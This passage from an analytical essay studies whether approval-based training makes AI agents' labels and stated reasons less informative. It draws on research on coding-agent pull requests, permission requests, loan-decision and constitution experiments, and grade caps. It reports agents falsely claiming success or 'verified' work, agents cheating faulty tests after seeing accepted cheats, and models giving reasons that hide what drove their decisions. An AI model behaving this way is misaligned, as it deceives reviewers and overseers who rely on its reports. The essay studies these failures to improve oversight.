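The maintenance agent used the label "security fix" most often. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined real requests of that kind. The researchers searched 33,596 agent requests for words such as "vulnerability" and "injection", then had a language model read each title and description to confirm that the request was about security, which left 675. Both steps relied on the request's own text, so the category is close to the agent's own claim, although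 no agent formally chose it.

The researchers used Semgrep, a program that searches for known patterns of insecure code, to scan the code before and after each change. In 104 requests (15.4%), the change introduced at least one new warning. Adding up their results for the five agents gives these totals:

| Outcome | Requests | With a new security warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
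| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

Merged requests did no better in the Semgrep scan than rejected ones. Warnings are only a partial measure of a request's worth, but if they were a good one, this result would mean that approval carries almost no information about worth. Semgrep can raise false alarms, and a change that triggers one minor warning may still fix a serious vulnerability. The scan also doesn't show whether a change fixed the intended problem. Rabbi and colleagues scanned only requests in the security group, so their results can't show whether "security" is a better or worse sign than any other label.

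The study did examine how well agents explained their changes. It counted a commit message as good if it said both what changed and why. Of the good messages, 45.6% belonged to accepted requests, compared with 58.0% of the rest. Much of this difference comes from the mix of agents, because Codex wrote mostly poor messages and had most of its requests accepted. For Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor, the two rates differed by no more than three percentage points. Requests with good messages were clearly less successful only for Devin, and they were somewhat more successful for Codex.

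Learning from these approvals would therefore give an agent little incentive to write better explanations, or more persuasive ones, at least of the kind this measure detects.

### Permission requests

Many agents also ask for approval while they work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, by default, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Each request is a small proposal, and a user may face hundreds in one session.

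Users approve nearly all permission requests from coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, cites an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97%. The same users reject 39% of plans, in which Claude describes a whole piece of work before starting.

A high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. (Testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start, so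 fatigue needn't explain the whole fall.)

These testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that real users would have to be several times more careful before anyone could learn much about safety from their approval.

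People's accounts of their own behaviour are more favourable than the experiment's results. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of survey respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully, though another participant said there was "no way" to go through them all. The survey and experiment figures don't directly contradict each other, because the survey asked about belief, the experiment measured behaviour, and they involved different groups of people.

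Even attentive users may learn very little from a permission request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a request that didn't reveal what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever that script contains. The request is accurate but doesn't help the user decide, just as a true label doesn't help the engineer if it repeats what the engineer can already see.

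A reviewer who approves nearly every request gives an agent little incentive to inflate its labels, but also provides little protection. When users approve 97% of requests, there are only 0.19 bits of uncertainty about each decision, so knowing the label can't improve predictions much. Suppose an agent retrained on its approvals had two labels, with approval rates of 98% and 96%. The ratio of the favoured label's use to the other's would grow by about 2% per round, and would take about 112 rounds to reach ten to one. With the earlier example's approval rates of 80% and 50%, it took five rounds.

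By contrast, users reject 39% of plans. That makes the uncertainty 0.96 bits and gives an agent much more to gain from learning which descriptions users like. An analyst looking for inflated labels in Claude Code's approval process should start with plans.

### Misreported success in real sessions

Agents also report on their work afterward, and these reports can be false even when the earlier proposal was accurate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 that the session record supported. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its work, for instance by saying a task had succeeded when it hadn't.

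The figure is about 18 episodes per 100 sessions, not the share of all reports that are false, and some sessions had more than one episode. The method also misses any false report that the developer didn't notice or corrected silently. Those missing cases matter most for studying labels that mislead reviewers, because a developer who is deceived doesn't object.

A stricter count gives a much lower figure, with severe cases of overstated success in 1.8% of sessions. Other researchers had a language model judge 8,600 sessions against a detailed definition of overstated success. A false claim counted as severe only if it had serious consequences or was flagrant, such as reporting the results of tests that the agent had never run. The sessions came from the researchers' own work and from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of sessions that developers chose to share, which also supplied part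 of Tang and colleagues' data.

In one milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The link may well have worked. But if an agent writes "verified" both for what it has checked and for reasonable guesses, readers can't tell which is which.

Both sets of figures come from people who record and share their sessions. *SWE-chat* describes the developers in its sample as early adopters who may not be typical. They might catch more errors than other users, or give agents harder tasks.

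Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes over time, but the rate of episodes fell, so misreporting may not have become more common. For example, if episodes fell from 40 to 25 per 100 sessions while misreporting rose from 20% to 28% of them, misreports would fall from eight to seven per 100 sessions. The mix of tools also changed. Misreporting was more common among episodes in command-line tools (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%), and most of the command-line sessions date from the first four months of 2026. The trend is compatible with agents learning to report success because people like to hear it, but doesn't establish that they are.

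The study also shows that severity ratings are hard to check. A language model rated how much damage each episode had done, and on a sample of 100 it matched the experts' agreed answer 64% of the time. Two experts working separately had agreed on only 71%. The model matched the experts 96% of the time on whether the problem had been resolved. If an agent began to call more of its findings "critical", a company would have trouble telling whether the agent was inflating its ratings, because even careful judges would often disagree about the same finding. The company would need clearer definitions, or several experts for each case, before it could use expert ratings as a reference.

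### Following one agent's labels over time

To find out whether approval makes an agent's labels less informative over time, researchers need to follow the same agent for months and compare what it said about its changes with how good they turned out to be. None of the studies above does this. Qi and colleagues tested whether fixes worked, but not whether agents' claims had become less reliable. Tang and colleagues followed misreporting over time, but only where developers complained. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) does not include the accuracy of an agent's labels over time in its list of what research on agents' pull requests has measured, which covers acceptance, failure, size, friction in review, developers' interventions, and the mood and themes of reviewers' comments.

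Much of the necessary data already exists. Some agents begin their pull request descriptions with Conventional Commits types such as "fix" or "feat", which are chosen from a fixed list before the request is merged or rejected. Researchers could take one agent, randomly sample merged and rejected requests from its first months and from a later period, and have experts judge them without seeing the type or the outcome. The same design would work for severity ratings or stated confidence, where the first sign of lost information might be that answers cluster at the top of the scale.

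Computers could do most of the checking of performance claims. Qi and colleagues' simpler test took at most 30 minutes per fix, so testing 100 fixes from each of two periods would take at most about 100 hours of computing, though samples of that size could miss a moderate decline.

The harder problem is that companies keep replacing the model behind an agent. A public log might show the label "fix" becoming less reliable in the same month that a new model arrived, but researchers couldn't tell from the log whether the developer had trained that model on maintainers' approvals. To separate the effect of such training from the effects of other changes to the model, they would need either the company's training records or an experiment in which they train a model on approvals and track how its stated reasons change.

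## Controlled experiments on how reasons change under reward and how readers respond

An experimenter can reward a model, hold everything else fixed, and compare the reasons it gives before and after, which a public log doesn't allow. The experiments closest to the maintenance agent's case rewarded models only for their decisions, but the reasons they gave also changed, though not always as the selection calculation predicts.

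### Reasons after training on decisions

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, to decide on invented loan applications. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model wrote out its reasoning and then recommended approval or rejection. Training used GRPO, and in the main run the model was rewarded whenever it approved a Canadian or rejected an American.

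The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps, and on 2,000 new applications its decisions followed nationality about 99.5% of the time. But it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually where it repeated the applicant's details.

But the model's reasoning did change with nationality. In one pair of applications that were otherwise identical, the applicant spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model called this shortfall too small to matter when the applicant was Canadian and a serious risk when the applicant was American. A reader could tell from the stated reason which way the model would decide but would learn nothing about the applicant's finances, as with a label that predicts approval but not worth.

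The researchers then tested whether the recommendation depended on the reasoning or came directly from the applicant's nationality. They took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. When the model could add to the old reasoning before it answered, about 75% stayed the same. In one case it added that the applicant's income was fairly high, and changed a rejection to an approval. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new one, only about 37% stayed the same.

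Nationality seems to have acted mostly by shaping the text, which then fixed the recommendation. This doesn't show that the model weighed the finances, because some of the reasoning ended in a verdict, such as that the applicant would struggle to repay. Frozen text of that kind already contains the answer. A stated reason can therefore affect a decision and still hide what drove it.

The researchers also tried rules based on other attributes, including ones a lender might reasonably consider, such as education. After training, the model cited the decisive attribute more often under some rules and less often under others. The direction tended to depend on its habits before training. If citing the attribute had gone along with right answers, citing it became more common. This is what selection predicts, but the shifts were modest. One likely cause is that once nearly every attempt is right,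 GRPO has little basis for preferring one reason to another. (These results are preliminary, because a language model judged whether each response had used the attribute, and that was often hard to decide.)

The experiment shows that reward can change what drives a model's decision without changing the reasons the model lists. No reviewer read those reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that they shift towards ones that reviewers approve.

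### Principles bent to fit a trained habit

A model may also have to justify itself against written rules. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, in five settings. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests in one setting, and for recommending the safe option, the risky option, the immediate reward or the delayed one in the other four. For each of about 230 training questions, the model wrote 16 responses and learned from the best and worst of them, and the researchers repeated this ten times. They then gave the model about 60 new questions per setting, along with a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned.

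The trained models increasingly broke the principles while appearing to apply them. A model trained to play safe had to choose between a garden that might hold treasures and a grove certain to hold useful tools. Under its constitution, it was supposed to seek the highest potential reward. It chose the grove and argued that certainty was the highest potential reward. If a model cites "payoff maximization" for both safe and risky choices, the name of the principle no longer helps a reader guess which choice the model recommended.

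Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated, or working backwards from a fixed conclusion). The average score rose over the ten rounds in every setting. But the evaluator's instructions listed ignoring the constitution as a sign that reasoning isn't genuine, so the score would rise with disobedience even if the style of argument stayed the same. The evaluator was also hard to calibrate. In one setting, the model still followed its constitution almost 60% of the time after the first round, yet the evaluator rated only 45% of its reasoning as at least mostly genuine. With an earlier version of the instructions, the evaluator had missed 20% of the motivated reasoning.

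More important for a reviewer, the model's reasoning sometimes misled the evaluator about whether the answer was correct. In one question, a samurai could have a fine sword now or a legendary one in a year, and the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose the fine sword, arguing that the legendary one might disappoint or no longer be needed. The evaluator accepted this as a reasonable reading and marked the choice correct. In such cases, the evaluator marked the same answer wrong when it saw it without the reasoning.

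Howe and Carroll describe the share of such cases as small but not negligible, but the cases are direct evidence that a written reason can make an AI reviewer perform worse than it would with no reason. Nobody had rewarded the model for persuading the evaluator, so this result doesn't show drift towards approval either. If a company used the evaluator's verdicts in training, though, the arguments that training reinforced would include those that had persuaded the evaluator.

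### Stated confidence

A model that states how sure it is chooses from a fixed scale, so stated confidence resembles a justification label more than free-form reasoning does. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested whether reward models react to stated confidence by attaching a confidence score to each answer in pairs where one answer was better than the other. When the worse answer had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models preferred the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

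So for confidence, approval depends on the label independently of the answer's quality. In the selection calculation, this condition makes the favoured label spread. The paper suggests that this dependence may explain why trained models are overconfident, but the test on reward models alone can't establish that.

The confidence that trained models state fits the explanation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that even before the reinforcement learning it studied, models mostly stated a few high confidence values, including for wrong answers. Fewer than 5% of responses gave a value below 0.5. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found the same pattern in six combinations of model and question set. In one small model, the internal components that set the stated confidence responded to the answer the model had committed to, but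 hardly to whether that answer was correct.

Rewarding accurate confidence doesn't necessarily fix this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, such a reward brought average confidence closer to the share of answers that were right, but the models got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no information about which answers are right. A company that asks its agent for calibrated severity ratings could get ratings that are just as uninformative.

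### Copying what was accepted

Agents can move towards whatever gets approved without being retrained. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents whose underlying models never changed. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the problem, or they could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

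In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. In live teams, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison alone could mislead, because some problems may be easier to cheat on than others. Vaid therefore planted the same kind of record for randomly comparable groups and changed one feature at a time. These results all come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

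| What the agent saw | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Empty record, and a sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no labels and no such sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat labelled accepted, without the sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| The cheat without labels, with the sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| The cheat labelled accepted, with the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

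The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Still, it appears that most of the increase came from seeing a cheat that worked, and that signs of approval then raised the share of agents who cheated from about two thirds to nearly all. Agents often cited the acceptance when they explained themselves. Rejection didn't undo the effect. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled rejected, and 59 of them cheated too.

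Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depended on whether the agent kept its conversation history. On a new problem with an empty record, in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

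This is the clearest case in these experiments of behaviour moving towards what a check has approved. However, the agents changed their work, not a label attached to it. They were also under unusual pressure because honest code could never pass, whereas the maintenance agent can often get an honestly labelled change approved. Its labels could still shift in the same way if it can read the approval log before it makes a proposal.

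The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside a controlled experiment. A platform for mathematical proofs automatically stored every accepted proof in a shared library, and agents that looked there for good technique found fraudulent proofs that the checker had accepted.

### Messages that drift from their meaning

Researchers had seen rewarded agents change the meaning of their messages well before language models wrote pull requests. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked two translation systems, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. Both were already competent when the researchers began training them together, rewarding the first only for the quality of the German translation.

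The German translations' BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100, rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Most of the German gain didn't require the English to drift, since the German score still reached 22.37 when the first system was frozen and only the second was trained. Adding a reward for plausible English limited the drift, and the German score rose to about 27.

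The English must still have carried information, because otherwise the German would have got worse. It had become a code that the second system could read but people could read less well, like the labels of an agent that swaps "security fix" and "cleanup". Lee and colleagues point out that a reward for plausible English preserves only its form, not its meaning. A grammatical sentence about democracy could in principle come to stand for two elephants and a lion. A fixed list of labels has the same weakness, because it guarantees that every label is a familiar phrase but not that the phrase keeps its meaning.

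*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) attributes such drift to speakers and listeners that learn at the same time and adapt to each other. An engineer who reads the labels with their ordinary meaning limits this drift to some extent. If a company trained an AI reviewer together with the maintenance agent, the two could develop private meanings for the labels that an outside auditor would misread.

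### Testing the sender and the receiver

Work on these invented languages also produced two tests that can be applied to approval logs. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls them positive signalling and positive listening. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening means that changing the message changes what the receiver does.

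Lowe and colleagues found agents that kept sending informative messages to others that ignored them. Two agents played games in which the payoffs changed every round, and each could send a free message before acting. In the smallest games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202, so the messages seemed to announce what the agent would do. The researchers then trained new agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery. The mutual information was still 0.198, even though the other agent never received the original messages.

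The same internal layers produced an agent's action and its message, so the two were related whether or not the other agent used the message. When the researchers used a separate network to produce the messages, the figure fell to 0.028. They also changed messages in 1,000 test games and measured the effect on the other agent's choice. The effect was close to zero in 89% to 99.9% of the games, depending on the size of the game. The receivers lost little by ignoring the messages, because the payoffs alone predicted the sender's action about as well as the payoffs and the message together.

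For an approval log, an analyst can apply the sender's test by auditing whether labels depend on worth. The receiver's test is whether the label changes the engineer's decision, and this requires an experiment that swaps labels. A strong correlation between labels and decisions is not enough, since the engineer might decide the same way from the code alone.

A correlation of zero can also mislead, as Lowe and colleagues show with a game in which the best response to a message depends on the payoffs. Suppose the engineer approves "security fix" only in the login code and "cleanup" only elsewhere, and all four combinations of label and location are equally common. Each label is then approved half the time, so the mutual information between label and decision is zero, even though swapping the label would reverse every decision.

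| | The label changes decisions | The label doesn't change decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels depend on worth | The engineer benefits from the label | The information goes to waste, or the engineer already has it from the code |
| Labels don't depend on worth | The label misleads the engineer, and the agent gains by using the favoured one | The label does no harm, but nobody needs it |

An audit alone can't separate the two columns, and a swapping experiment alone can't separate the two rows. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, likewise notes that informative signals don't guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore them.

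Messages can also improve outcomes when sending them doesn't reduce the sender's reward. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), agents that shared a common reward did best when they could send such messages. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had language models divide scarce resources, with and without conversation beforehand. Under the most competitive conditions, talk raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% and the share of rounds in which they avoided claiming more than the supply from 21.8% to 69.5%. Even competitors want to avoid a failed round, so this fits the theory that labels keep some information where the two sides' aims overlap. The result doesn't show how the talk would change if one side were repeatedly rewarded for winning the other's consent.

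### How people respond to a written reason

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reading a reason for or against an answer changes how plausible people find it. The researchers took 100 everyday multiple-choice questions, half on social situations and half on general common sense, and kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote a reason for and a reason against every answer. People rated each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the reason for it, the reason against it or both. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no reasons.

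| Reasons shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | Gap | General: right answer | General: wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Reading a reason either for or against an answer narrowed the gap between how readers judged right and wrong answers by a quarter to a half. GPT-4o had argued both for and against every answer, so the existence of a supporting reason carried no information about which answer was right. A perfect reader might still have learned something from the quality of each argument, but these readers became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

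A supporting reason raised the ratings of wrong answers and, surprisingly, lowered those of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people take an argument for something obvious as a hint that it isn't so obvious. Part of the drop could come from the comparison with the earlier study, whose raters may have used the scale differently. That can't explain the contrast between reasons for and against, because the researchers collected both in the same way.

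They also had 17 language models rate the same answers, for a total of 13,600 ratings. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers narrowed for the models too, but a supporting reason raised their ratings of both. An agent with an AI reviewer would therefore gain by arguing for everything. With human reviewers like these, it would gain by arguing only for its weak proposals, and the presence of an argument could become a sign of weakness. The experiment shows these incentives, but it doesn't show an agent drifting toward either strategy, because nobody rewarded GPT-4o for moving the ratings.

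### AI judges with planted labels

The reasons an AI system may write for its verdicts on proposals can depend on labels as well. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models judge document summaries. In most of the tests, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries in a pair, so they differed little in quality. The judges saw each pair without labels, with labels naming a language model or an older method as the source, with those labels reversed, or with an impressive but meaningless badge.

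When the researchers showed reversed labels and then revealed the correct ones, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries stayed the same. Some of this large effect may come from being asked to look again. A comparison group that got a second look without new labels would have shown how much.

The evidence on explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues report that even when a label left the verdict unchanged, the explanation differed from the original by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, a distance that large would make the two texts nearly opposite in meaning, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, but the wording was unstable under either interpretation.

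It is less clear that the new wording followed the label. The researchers scored an explanation 1 if it was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it was closer to a description of the other label. The average was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.10 or less for the other three models. An average below 0.5 means that more explanations were closer to the other label. So irrelevant labels changed what these judges wrote, but the scores don't establish that the judges built their explanations around the labels. The experiment also can't show drift, because the models received no reward during it.

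If a company's AI reviewer approves a change and writes that it closes a security hole, that explanation may be partly based on the label the agent gave the change. An analyst who used such explanations to check the labels could find that the two agree because the label influenced the explanation.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest books or films, have faced the same problem, but their users can eventually check an explanation against the item itself. In 2005 Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney had people rate a recommended book after seeing only an explanation, then rate it again after looking into the book. A higher first rating meant the explanation had oversold the book. Showing how similar readers had rated the book led people to overestimate it. Explanations based on the book's content or on the person's own earlier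 ratings led to more accurate first ratings. Bilgic and Mooney argued that accuracy matters more than persuasion in the long run because it earns users' trust.

Researchers need to check both the average difference between the two ratings and whether the first ratings rise and fall with the second. Suppose a reader would give two books 2 stars and two others 4 stars after reading them. An explanation that leads the reader to expect 3 stars from all four has an average error of zero, but doesn't help the reader choose. Similarly, a confidence score can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones.

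A later experiment distinguished three aims of an explanation: making people want to try an item, helping them choose well, and making them trust the system. It explained items chosen at random instead of recommended ones, so the explanations could be favourable, neutral or unfavourable. This matters because the maintenance agent gives reasons only for changes it submits for approval, and a system that explains only what it recommends never has to help anyone turn something down. More recent work on social-media recommendations found that people who already valued the system gained the most from explanations. The gain was in how well the explanations met users' needs, which can improve even if users' choices don't.

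None of these experiments trained a system on users' responses, so they show only that persuasiveness and usefulness can differ. But their two-step rating would suit code review. An engineer could estimate the chance that a change is good from its label and stated reason, then estimate it again after a full review. If the engineer expected 80% of changes labeled "security fix" to be good, and full reviews lowered that to 53%, the label would have inflated the first estimate by 27 percentage points. The engineer may keep the second estimate close to the first to seem consistent, so a colleague who hasn't seen the label should do the full review.

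## Trials of remedies and what reviewers can do

The most direct remedy for an inflated label is to limit how often anyone can use it. Universities have done this with A's, and economists have worked out when such a limit should restore honest labelling. An online labour market reworded its rating scale, and Cornell University published how common high grades were in each course. All of these trials involved people, and an AI proposer may respond differently.

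### Limits on high grades

In 2004 Princeton asked its departments to limit A-range grades to 35% of undergraduate coursework. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the share fell from 47% in 2001–04 to 41.8% in 2010–13. But the steepest drop came in the two years before the policy took effect, and grades rose again after 2009 as the university monitored them less closely. A committee that reviewed the policy concluded that sustained discussion of grading might work as well as numerical targets. It found no evidence that the policy had harmed most graduates' careers, but students felt they were competing for scarce A's.

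Princeton's faculty dropped the targets in October 2014 and let each department set its own standards (Princeton University, *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy*, 2014). The A-range share was 39.3% in 2005 and 66.7% twenty years later (Office of the Dean of the College, *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*). The committee's chair, Clarence Rowley, said that relying on departments may have been "overly optimistic" (Cipriano, *A’s Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight*, 2026). Grades rose at other universities too, so these figures don't show how much the targets had held grades down. At Harvard, the share of A's fell by seven percentage points after a critical report, before any cap existed. Discussion seems able to lower grades quickly, but at Princeton the effect didn't last.

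Wellesley College limited the average grade instead. From autumn 2004, introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students had to average no more than 3.33, a B-plus, unless the professor explained the exception in a letter. Only departments with high grades had to change, so Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana could compare them with departments that already complied (*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, 2014). Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the others. The share of straight A's, which had been 29%, fell by 14 percentage points. Professors gave more B's, but the number of very low grades barely rose.

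In the departments that complied, enrolment in courses under the limit fell by roughly a sixth relative to other departments, and the number of students majoring in their subjects fell by about a quarter. Students also rated their professors lower. A professor who had tightened standards alone would have faced the same losses, which is one reason for a college to set the limit for everyone.

Black students' grades fell by 0.36 points, about twice the average drop, and students with low entry scores saw similar falls. Butcher and colleagues offer two explanations. High grades may have hidden real differences in learning, in which case the college could now direct its support better, or the new pressure over grades may itself have hurt some students' work. Grades that are more spread out can carry more information, but they don't necessarily do so. The study measured how grades changed, not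 whether they became a better guide to later performance, so it can't settle the question.

Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 for a cap on A's, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. From autumn 2027, a course can give A's to up to 20% of its students plus four more. That allows six A's in a class of 10, eight in a class of 20 and 24 in a class of 100. Holland (2026), in *Response to “An Improved Grade Cap Amendment”*, defends the extra four as a way to treat small classes generously without drawing a sharp line between lectures and seminars. *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment* (2026), a rival faculty proposal, supports a cap but objects to this one, mainly because of the extra four, though it grants some merit to the argument that small courses attract motivated students.

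Critics object that the cap penalises strong groups. The Harvard Crimson's *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) cites Mathematics 55, an advanced course, and the university orchestra, which requires an audition. Suppose 15 of 20 students in a selective class do work that would earn an A elsewhere in the college. Only eight can get an A under the cap, the same number as in a weaker class of that size, so the other seven must get a lower grade. Anyone who compares transcripts from the two classes will then underrate those seven students.

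A cap can also change what teachers reward. In The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (2026), a lecturer in physical theatre describes giving more weight to written assignments, attendance and punctuality, because students can see why they lost marks. He worries about having to give a B to his best performer. Rinard plans to avoid some of these problems by comparing students with each other only within the A range. Students who meet a fixed standard on written exams will earn a grade in that range, and a harder multiple-choice exam will decide whether they get an A or an A-minus.

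### A budget of labels

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that a limit can make reports honest if it covers many decisions at once. In their first example, two people vote on a question, and each cares about it either strongly or mildly. If they disagree, the better outcome is what the person who cares more wants. But if the decision depends on asking them how much they care, both will claim to care strongly.

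Suppose the two people vote on many separate questions, and each must claim strong feelings on exactly half the questions, which is how often they really have such feelings. Claiming to care about one question then means giving up that claim on another. A person who moves a strong claim from a question they care about to one they don't will tend to win the less important votes. So the best strategy is to be as truthful as the quota allows.

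The general method has three steps. The organiser works out how often each report would be true, gives everyone a budget of reports in those proportions, and then decides every case as if the reports were true. By chance, the real mix will rarely match the budget exactly, so people have to misreport a few cases. With $K$ decisions, the share of forced misreports shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. (The original proof needed a small repair, which Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, supplied. The share of lies still vanishes.)

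Suppose the company lets the maintenance agent label exactly 15% of its changes "security fix", because a reference labeller has found that 15% of them really are. The agent has one real security fix and one cleanup, and the engineer approves whatever has the label. Suppose the agent gains 1.2 if the real fix is approved and 1 if the cleanup is approved. Without a limit, it labels both as security fixes. If it can use the label only once, it labels the real fix. The extra 0.2 might come from a training signal that also counts whether changes survive in use.

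If the agent uses all 150 labels correctly in a quarter with 1,000 changes, 90% of the labelled changes are good, compared with 43% of the rest. The label then gives 0.092 bits of information about whether a change is good. When the agent put the label on 600 changes, it gave 0.004 bits.

The budget stops working when the true mix of changes shifts. In each row below, the agent has 150 labels for 1,000 changes, and half of all changes and 90% of the real security fixes are good.

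| Real security fixes | Use of the 150 labels | Good among labelled changes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 go to other changes | 62% |
| 150 | All are correct | 90% |
| 250 | All are correct, but 100 real fixes go without one | 90% |

The label appears on 15% of logged changes in every row, so the budget also removes the rising share that might have alerted an analyst. Making the 15% a maximum instead of an exact quota would let an honest agent leave labels unused in the first row, but an agent that wants approvals would still use them all.

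The length of the budget period matters too. With three labels for every 20 changes, chance alone would make the budget wrong for about 6% of changes on average. With 150 labels for every 1,000, the figure is under 1%. But a real shift takes longer to correct when the period is long, and an agent that uses up its labels early can't flag a serious vulnerability in the last week. The company could allow extra labels if someone audits each of those changes.

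Even with a stable mix, the theory may not fit code review. If the agent values every approval equally, it has no reason to reserve the label for real security fixes. It could label 150 changes at random and get just as many approvals, and the label would carry no information.

The problem can get worse when the engineer also reads the code. Suppose the label raises the chance of approval from 80% to 95% for a real security fix, and from 30% to 90% for a cleanup. The label adds 15 percentage points to the fix and 60 to the cleanup, so an agent that wants as many approvals as possible would use its budget on cleanups. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's method, by contrast, the decision depends only on the reports. They also assume that nobody's gains depend on what others privately know. That assumption fails for an engineer who cares whether changes are good. An approximately truthful equilibrium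 still exists in that case, but there may be others that are far from truthful.

A quota can apply to decisions instead of labels. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), the receiver fixes how often to take each action, then uses the available information to choose the best cases for each. The paper shows that this can be optimal even when the receiver is unsure what the sender wants. An engineer might approve the 500 most promising of every 1,000 changes, so the agent couldn't get more changes approved by calling everything essential. But this also depends on a stable mix of good and bad changes. If only 300 of the 1,000 changes were good one quarter, the engineer would have to approve at least 200 bad ones.

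### Rewording the scale

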